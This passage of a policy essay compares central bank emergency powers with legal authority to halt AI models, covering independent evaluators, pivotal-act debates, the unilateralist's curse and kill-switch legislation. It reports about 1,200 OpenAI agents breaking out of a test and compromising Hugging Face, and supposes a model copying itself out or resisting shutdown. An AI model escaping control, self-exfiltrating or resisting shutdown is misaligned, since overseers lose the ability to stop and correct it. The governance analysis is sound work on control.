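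The secrecy leaves almost everyone else dependent on the judgement of two companies and a few government agencies. Independent cryptographers cannot check whether the threat is as distant as the companies say. A hospital or a bank in another country cannot tell which of its systems to replace first. The NSA has a conflict of interest, because it breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American networks, and an unpublished weakness could help it break them. The companies had good reason to tell a government before the public, but choosing which government to tell was a foreign policy decision, and no legislature had told them how to make it.

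### Examiners inside the company

Independent evaluators could make such decisions easier to review. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access like that of its own employees. It compared them to resident bank examiners, officials who work full-time inside large banks. The METR staff can publish their findings, and Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto the reports. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

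An outsider who already knows the company can recognise a problem much sooner than an investigator who arrives after a crisis. The New York Fed had to value Bear Stearns's assets overnight because it had never examined them. METR's right to publish is unusual, since American bank examiners' reports are confidential. But a bank examiner works for a government agency that can order the bank to change, and the bank cannot send her away. METR can warn the public, but it has no legal power to stop a training run, and its access depends on an arrangement that Anthropic chose to offer. Even a narrow redaction can remove the evidence readers need to judge a warning.

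Amodei wants the law to require embedded evaluators at every frontier developer. In the meantime, the White House is relying on a voluntary accord that President Trump signed in September with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December and to meet January deadlines for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The accord remains nonbinding (Political Wire, 2026, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*), and the auditors have a reason to please the companies that hire them.

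### Proposals for a standing body and a plan

In *The AI Power Paradox* (2023), political scientist Ian Bremmer and DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman proposed a Geotechnology Stability Board to prepare for AI crises. It would be modeled on the Financial Stability Board, through which central banks, finance ministries and regulators from the major economies watch for dangers to the world financial system. They argued that AI changes too fast for treaty negotiations and that its dangers cross borders, so technical experts should look for threats to stability and coordinate the response without stifling useful innovation.

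Governments might plausibly accept the proposal, since the Financial Stability Board has worked since 2009 without any power to bind its members. Without that power, a similar body for AI could not stop a model. It could spread a warning quickly and help governments agree on what to do, but each government would still need authority under its own law to act.

Government planning has so far concentrated on technical response. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) recommended adding AI to the playbooks that federal agencies follow after a cyberattack and to the standards for incident response teams. These changes would help agencies contain an attack, but they would not authorize anyone to order a developer to shut down a model.

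*AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), by the policy researcher Akash Wasil and colleagues, starts instead from three disaster scenarios: a model escapes human control, a foreign actor steals a powerful model's weights, and users bypass a public model's safeguards to develop a biological weapon. For each, it examines whether the US government could detect the threat, prevent it and respond. Planning by scenario is useful because each disaster calls for a different power. Recalling a public model does nothing about a stolen copy, and a government can do little about an escaped model until its developer notices and reports the escape.

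## Where the comparison with central banks holds for AI and where it fails

Some AI researchers already borrow from financial regulation. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) proposes to give AI developers the kind of buffers, stress tests and coordinated responses that regulators introduced for banks after 2008, because the two problems are analogous "at least structurally". Emergency action is a harder comparison:

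| Feature | Central banks in 2008 and 2012 | An AI emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Legal power | A law or treaty that named the institution | Mostly laws written for other purposes |
| Who can act | One central bank for each currency | Several agencies, many governments and every leading developer |
| Consent | Firms and states had to accept the help | A developer may refuse to stop |
| Reversal | Borrowers repay and the bank sells its assets | A halt can end, but nobody can recall published model weights |
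| Feedback | Market prices within hours | Often only the absence of a disaster |
| Financial stake | Profits go to the state | A company gains if its rivals stop |
| Borders | One country or currency area, with effects beyond it | Models and copies of them can run almost anywhere |
| Judgment afterwards | Courts and legislatures kept their power | They would keep it after a temporary halt, but perhaps not after a more drastic act |

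### One institution with a mandate, or many without

A vague law can still settle who holds a power. Section 13(3) left a great deal open about collateral, but it clearly gave the power to the Fed alone, so Congress knew whose power to cut in 2010. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that delegation to bodies such as central banks works because legislatures and voters can monitor them, assess their performance and take the power back. That is much harder when a government department, a state governor and several companies might each act under a different law or none. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists as open questions which American agency should control an "Off Switch" for AI, what the chain of command would be, and how to keep unauthorized people from using the switch to seize power.

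AI companies understand their models better than any agency does, and governments need their advice. But Rost cites the philosopher David Estlund, who calls it the "expert/boss fallacy" to infer that someone has a right to give orders because she knows more. Central bankers also knew more about money than most legislators, yet their power came from a law.

An American AI regulator would also lack the Fed's independence. Since June 2026 a president has been able to dismiss the heads of other independent agencies at will, so Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, expects any new regulator to follow the party in power. He would have Congress create an industry-funded body, modelled on the one that polices American stockbrokers and overseen by a government supervisor. Only the body's board could remove its members. The drawback is industry influence, since the companies would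 elect nearly half of the board.

### Orders, loans and the ability to stop

AIG had no other lender, but its board still chose the Fed's loan over bankruptcy. A developer ordered to shut down a model has not consented, so the order needs a clearer legal basis than a loan does.

Orders are also easier to challenge afterwards. AIG's shareholders got no damages because their shares would have been worthless without the rescue. A developer ordered to halt a training run can show a court what it lost compared with finishing the run. If its idle computers cost $5 million a day, a ten-day halt costs it at least $50 million.

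A halt is easier to undo than many other decisions about AI. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes how the two Claude models returned in stages after the Commerce Department's June order, once Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the reported bypass. Being easy to undo is a reason to stop first when in doubt, but stopping can also do harm. Perez compares it to pressing the red button beside an escalator, which can save a trapped rider but can injure others if pressed without cause. A sudden shutdown could similarly harm a hospital that relied on a model.

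Central banks knew they could carry out a rescue, because they create the money they lend. An official who orders an AI system shut down may find that nobody can stop it, or that nobody knows whose it is. In July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke out of an internal test. About 700 of them compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. During those four days, even an official with full legal authority would not have known which developer to call.

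Perez also had two language models classify 1,213 incidents of harm from AI, and found that nobody stopped the system in about 80 per cent of them. Where a stop had been possible, the missing element was usually legal or institutional authority for economic and social harms, and technical means for physical harms and harms involving agents. The results are rough because they rely on a model's estimate of what somebody could have done, but they suggest that better laws would solve only part of the problem, and perhaps the smaller part in the emergencies people fear most.

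### What a quiet year can show

An official who shuts down a dangerous AI model may see nothing happen afterward, whereas Draghi could watch bond yields fall within hours of his speech.

Suppose she thinks the model is equally likely to have a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe this year or no chance at all. If she leaves it running and the year passes quietly, the probability that it was dangerous falls only from 50 to 47 per cent. If she shuts it down, she learns nothing from a quiet year, because she would expect one either way. The argument from results was already weak for central banks, and here there are almost no results to base it on. Narrow fixes are an exception, since testers can check at once whether a filter blocks a known bypass.

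The officials who judge a rescue should also not profit from it. The Fed, for example, hands its profits to the Treasury. An AI company that stops its own work gives up revenue, which is some evidence that it is sincere. But a company that wants its rivals stopped stands to gain, so outsiders have reason to doubt its estimate of the danger, even if that estimate is honest.

### Foreign users and later judges

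The June order cut off users in every country, though only Americans elect the government that issued it. The ECB's decisions also affected people who had no say in choosing its leaders, but the euro countries at least shared a treaty, a court and seats on the bank's council, none of which a foreign hospital has when it loses access to an American model.

The power to judge officials afterwards has carried over better to AI. In February and March 2026 the Trump administration designated Anthropic a supply chain risk and ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. In August Judge Rita Lin struck down the blacklisting and ruled that it violated the company's constitutional rights, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). Her ruling came six months after the first measures, much sooner than the first judgments on AIG and OMT. It depended on the government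 still answering to courts, which some proposals for ending the danger from AI would put in doubt.

### Planning for a pivotal act

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to work on the risk that AI could kill everyone, thinks temporary halts only delay the disaster. He argues that someone must perform a *pivotal act*, a single action that ends the danger.

He expects that once one developer can build an AI capable of destroying the world, five others will be able to do so within about two years. A careful developer that builds only weak, safe systems does nothing to stop them, he argues, and an agreement among the leading developers only delays the threat unless progress in hardware and software halts everywhere. He concludes that whoever first controls a sufficiently powerful system must use it to prevent anyone else from building an uncontrolled one.

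In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), Andrew Critch, another AI researcher, accepts much of this but rejects the conclusion. He agrees that advanced AI could cause human extinction, and that at least one project will probably go wrong if the world lets them all continue. But he doesn't think the leading developer must stop the others itself. He argues that well before it has a system powerful enough to do that, it will have weaker ones that are still surprising, which it can show to influential people who had doubted the danger. Those people can then help regulate the technology.

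Critch also thinks the plan does harm long before anyone carries it out. A company that intends to shut down its rivals by force must hire people who will tolerate a hostile stance towards everyone else. Other institutions stop trusting it. Employees who leave tell competitors about the plan, and the competitors' staff then fear for their physical safety and take more risks to win the race. If the company does gain a powerful system, its staff will feel pressure to use it quickly, before someone stops them. Critch wants humanity to have some emergency means of shutting down runaway AI, but he objects to AI companies planning it.

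A reader of the essay replied that calling this the job of the United Nations is no use if nobody can persuade the UN to care. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch proposes that many people and institutions bring about the change through several smaller acts. A comment on Critch's essay paraphrases Yudkowsky as answering that Critch's own example would still need steps that are not now politically acceptable.

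The central bank record partly supports Yudkowsky. The ECB stopped a panic with a single announcement after governments had struggled for two years. Congress approved money for rescues only after markets had crashed, which suggests that legislators respond more to visible damage than to forecasts. If an AI catastrophe leaves no second chance, that response would come too late.

The record supports Critch on most points. The ECB acted under a treaty, with a vote of its council and the public support of Germany and France, and it did not disable anyone. Both the ECB and the Fed gave others time to act but did not end the danger for good. The ECB announced three more bond programmes over the next ten years, and the Fed had to step in again in 2020 and 2023.

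*Pivotal acts means something specific*, which defends the concept, calls the absence of any past pivotal act a very weak argument against it, because powerful AI is new in world history. That is reasonable, but anyone who sets history aside for this reason cannot also cite Draghi's speech as a precedent.

### The unilateralist's curse

A decisive act becomes riskier as more people can carry it out. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a group in which each member can take an action that affects everyone. Each acts only if she believes the action will serve the common good, and none is biased. The most optimistic member still decides for all of them, and she is likely to be the one who has overestimated the benefits most.

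If each of N people independently has a probability p of wrongly favouring a harmful act, the probability that at least one of them does is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With seven people and a p of 0.2, the harmful act goes ahead 79 per cent of the time if any one of them may act alone. If at least five of the seven must agree, it goes ahead about 0.5 per cent of the time.

Agreement has a cost when action is needed. Suppose that each judge also has a probability of 0.2 of wrongly opposing an act that would prevent a disaster:

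| Who must agree | A harmful act goes ahead | A needed act fails |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of seven | 79% | 0.001% |
| Four of seven | 3% | 3% |
| Five of seven | 0.5% | 15% |
| All seven | 0.001% | 79% |

The five-vote rule blocks needed acts far more often when the evidence is unclear. If each judge recognises a needed act only 60 per cent of the time, the rule blocks it in 58 per cent of cases.

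Bostrom and colleagues treat the bottom row as the same curse in reverse, and give UN Security Council vetoes as an example. A voluntary pause that works only if all seven leading developers join has this problem. If each has a 0.2 probability of wrongly refusing, the pause fails 79 per cent of the time. The curse is therefore an argument against both a lone rescuer and any safety plan that needs every developer's consent.

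The Fed's emergency loans normally need five votes out of seven too, but the first Bear Stearns loan needed the votes of all four available governors. On the assumptions in the table, four independent judges who all had to agree would block a needed loan 59 per cent of the time. Real governors confer and read the same staff papers, so they agree more often than independent judges would.

Voting also protects less when judges share evidence, because they can then make the same mistakes. If all seven judges always err together, every voting rule lets through 20 per cent of harmful acts. If they err together in half of all cases and independently in the rest, the five-vote rule lets through 10 per cent, compared with 0.5 per cent when their errors are always independent. This is a realistic worry for AI. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein 2026) reports that the government's case for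 the June order relied on a demonstration by one outside company, reportedly Amazon. If seven officials all relied on that demonstration, requiring their votes would add little protection over letting one official decide.

When people cannot consult one another, Bostrom and colleagues advise each of them to require a larger estimated benefit before acting. In their model, someone who knows that one other person could act should go ahead only if the estimated benefit is at least half the typical error in such estimates. With four potential actors, the estimated benefit should be at least as large as the typical error.

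*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that acting without permission has usually done more good than harm. Bostrom and colleagues concede that history may support this. Their example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War although most colleagues with access would presumably have opposed it. They suggest that people may remember the successes better, and that strong pressure to conform may once have offset the curse. Ellsberg also differs from someone who performs a pivotal act, because he gave the public information and left the decision about the war to others.

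### A regulator stretches its statute

Suppose evaluators find that a model is trying to copy itself to outside computers during training. A regulator orders the developer to pause training for two weeks, under a product safety law that does not mention software.

A regulator's temporary order that an AI developer pause its work is the closest AI equivalent of the Fed's loans. A named official acts under an existing statute, the developer can resume later, and a court can still rule on the order. The main difference is that the developer, unlike the Fed's borrowers, never agreed to it. The regulator's position is strong if outsiders have seen the evidence and she immediately asks the legislature for clearer authority. It becomes much weaker if she renews the order every two weeks without ever asking for that authority.

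The June order shows how far officials can stretch a statute. Rozenshtein found its legal framework plausible but called the order a "standardless export letter". After Bloomberg published the letter, Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* was more sceptical. The Commerce Department had cited a rule about military intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, but the order covered foreigners from every country. The rules on foreigners inside the United States also require a "release" of technology, and a person who sends a question to a model gets an answer without seeing the model's weights or code. The department could reply that rivals can train their own models on such answers, but the same rules exempt compiled software, even though experts can reverse-engineer it with effort.

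### A company keeps a dangerous discovery secret

Suppose a company's model finds a way to turn a common medicine into a poison, and the company tells only its own government. Anthropic and OpenAI made a similar choice about cryptography in December.

Keeping quiet needs no special authority, and the company can publish later if it was wrong, whereas nobody can undo publication. But if seven companies make the same discovery and each has a 20 per cent chance of wrongly publishing it, the chance that all seven keep it secret is only 21 per cent. The company should therefore treat secrecy as temporary and use the time to prepare defences.

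Telling a government can be irreversible too. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium could set off a chain reaction, and at first he decided to tell no one. When war broke out he confided in colleagues because he feared a German bomb. Bostrom and colleagues write that this triggered Britain's atomic bomb project. Rotblat later left the American project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the chance that the United States would use the bomb offensively.

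The company's silence is therefore easy to justify for a limited time, but its choice of whom to tell needs more scrutiny. The company could justify its actions more easily if a law named the agency to notify, required that agency to work on defences, and set a date for reconsidering whether to publish.

### Someone disables other developers' systems

In the hardest case, a company or agency believes a rival is about to lose control of a dangerous model. The company or agency then disables every other developer's systems without a law, a court order or anyone's consent.

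No central bank did anything like this. The ECB came closest when it capped emergency credit to Greek banks, but it was limiting its own lending under rules that let it make that decision. In the AI case, the actor has no mandate to stretch. A company would also be removing its competitors and might be left with the only powerful systems, so courts and legislatures could then depend on the company they had to judge.

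An agency acting inside its own country has a slightly better case. Under Gross's model, an official may break the law openly and then submit to the judgment of others, and a legislature could choose to punish the official or ratify the act. The model does not fit a company, which holds no public office. It also doesn't fit action abroad, because no legislature can ratify an act on behalf of another country's citizens, and that country's government might treat the act as an attack.

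Even the aim of preventing extinction could at most make such an act excusable. Few people would blame an actor who was certain, and right, that it was necessary. But she is one of several who could have acted, and the one who does is likely to have overestimated the need. If no catastrophe follows, nobody will be able to tell whether she prevented one. A government that thinks it may need this power should ask its legislature to create and limit it.

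### Designing emergency powers

Legislatures could write emergency powers over AI into law before anyone needs them. Perez surveyed 40 laws and other instruments on AI in the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam, and found that only seven contained binding duties about stopping a system. *Scaling Laws, Radical Optionality* (Rozenshtein, Winter and Bullock, 2026) discusses the case for building government capacity now, while the risks remain deeply uncertain.

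A precisely defined power may not cover the emergency that actually occurs. Representative Ted Lieu's *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a large developer to shut down a model, but only after determining that an incident had occurred, such as the model resisting a shutdown or causing ten deaths. The bill excludes incidents during structured testing, so it might not have covered the agents that attacked Hugging Face. A broader power would cover more emergencies but also be easier to misuse. It is safer to keep the trigger fairly broad and set strict limits on who can use the power and for how long.

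A second signature from an elected official, or from a minister who answers to one, would make somebody accountable to voters. S&P Global (2026) reports that the June order did not go through even an interagency review, and that the official in charge of export controls said none was required. Lieu's bill requires the Secretary to consult two other senior officials, but it does not require their agreement.

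Politicians may refuse to sign for electoral reasons, or sign to punish a company they dislike. In the United States, the president can dismiss both signatories, so two signatures may reflect only the president's wishes. The check is more useful if an independent evaluator must first confirm the danger from separate evidence, which also makes shared mistakes less likely. The check takes time, so an official might act alone for the first day or two and need the signature to continue.

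An expiry date forces someone to decide again whether an emergency measure should continue. Lieu's bill sets no expiry date for a shutdown order, and the June restrictions ended through informal negotiation. But a developer could wait for an order to expire while the model remained unsafe. Letting the official renew the order solves this, provided the official must give fresh reasons each time. Perez adds that most laws on stopping AI neglect the conditions for restarting it. Without those conditions, a developer does not know what to fix, and an official can keep changing the standard.

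Officials should keep records from the start and disclose them later. Just Security noted that secrecy about the June order led some people to suspect that the government was targeting Anthropic because of its dispute with the Pentagon. In that dispute, the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described the record justifying the government's actions as "slim". Good records would have helped the government if its reasons were sound.

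Publishing details too early could help attackers bypass a model's safeguards. The Fed's delayed release of borrowers' names is a useful precedent, but a fixed delay of a year or two may be too short for a flaw that takes ten years to repair. Lieu's bill would require developers to preserve a model's weights and operating data, and the Secretary to report each order to Congress. It would also exempt companies' confidential submissions from public records laws, without a time limit. A legislature could instead let a court keep specific details secret for longer and require the rest to be released.

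Finally, somebody outside the agency must be able to change the outcome. Legion LegalTech, a legal technology company and Anthropic customer, asked a federal court to cancel the June order, according to The Next Web (2026). The government lifted the restrictions about a week later. Under Lieu's bill, a developer would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the request would fail if the Secretary did not answer within five days. The developer could also go to a federal appeals court, but the bill sets no deadline for that court.

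Judges may know too little about AI to overrule an agency quickly, and a mistaken ruling could put a dangerous model back into use. The order should therefore normally stay in force during the review, as it would under Lieu's bill when a developer asks the Secretary to reconsider. The court could then hear its own technical experts and rule within weeks. If it found the order unlawful, it could end the halt and make the government compensate the developer. Compensation would not help the hospital that lost access, and the prospect of paying it might make an official hesitate when she should act. A legislature can reduce that hesitation by making the state liable instead of the official, as long as she acted in good faith and kept a record of her reasons.
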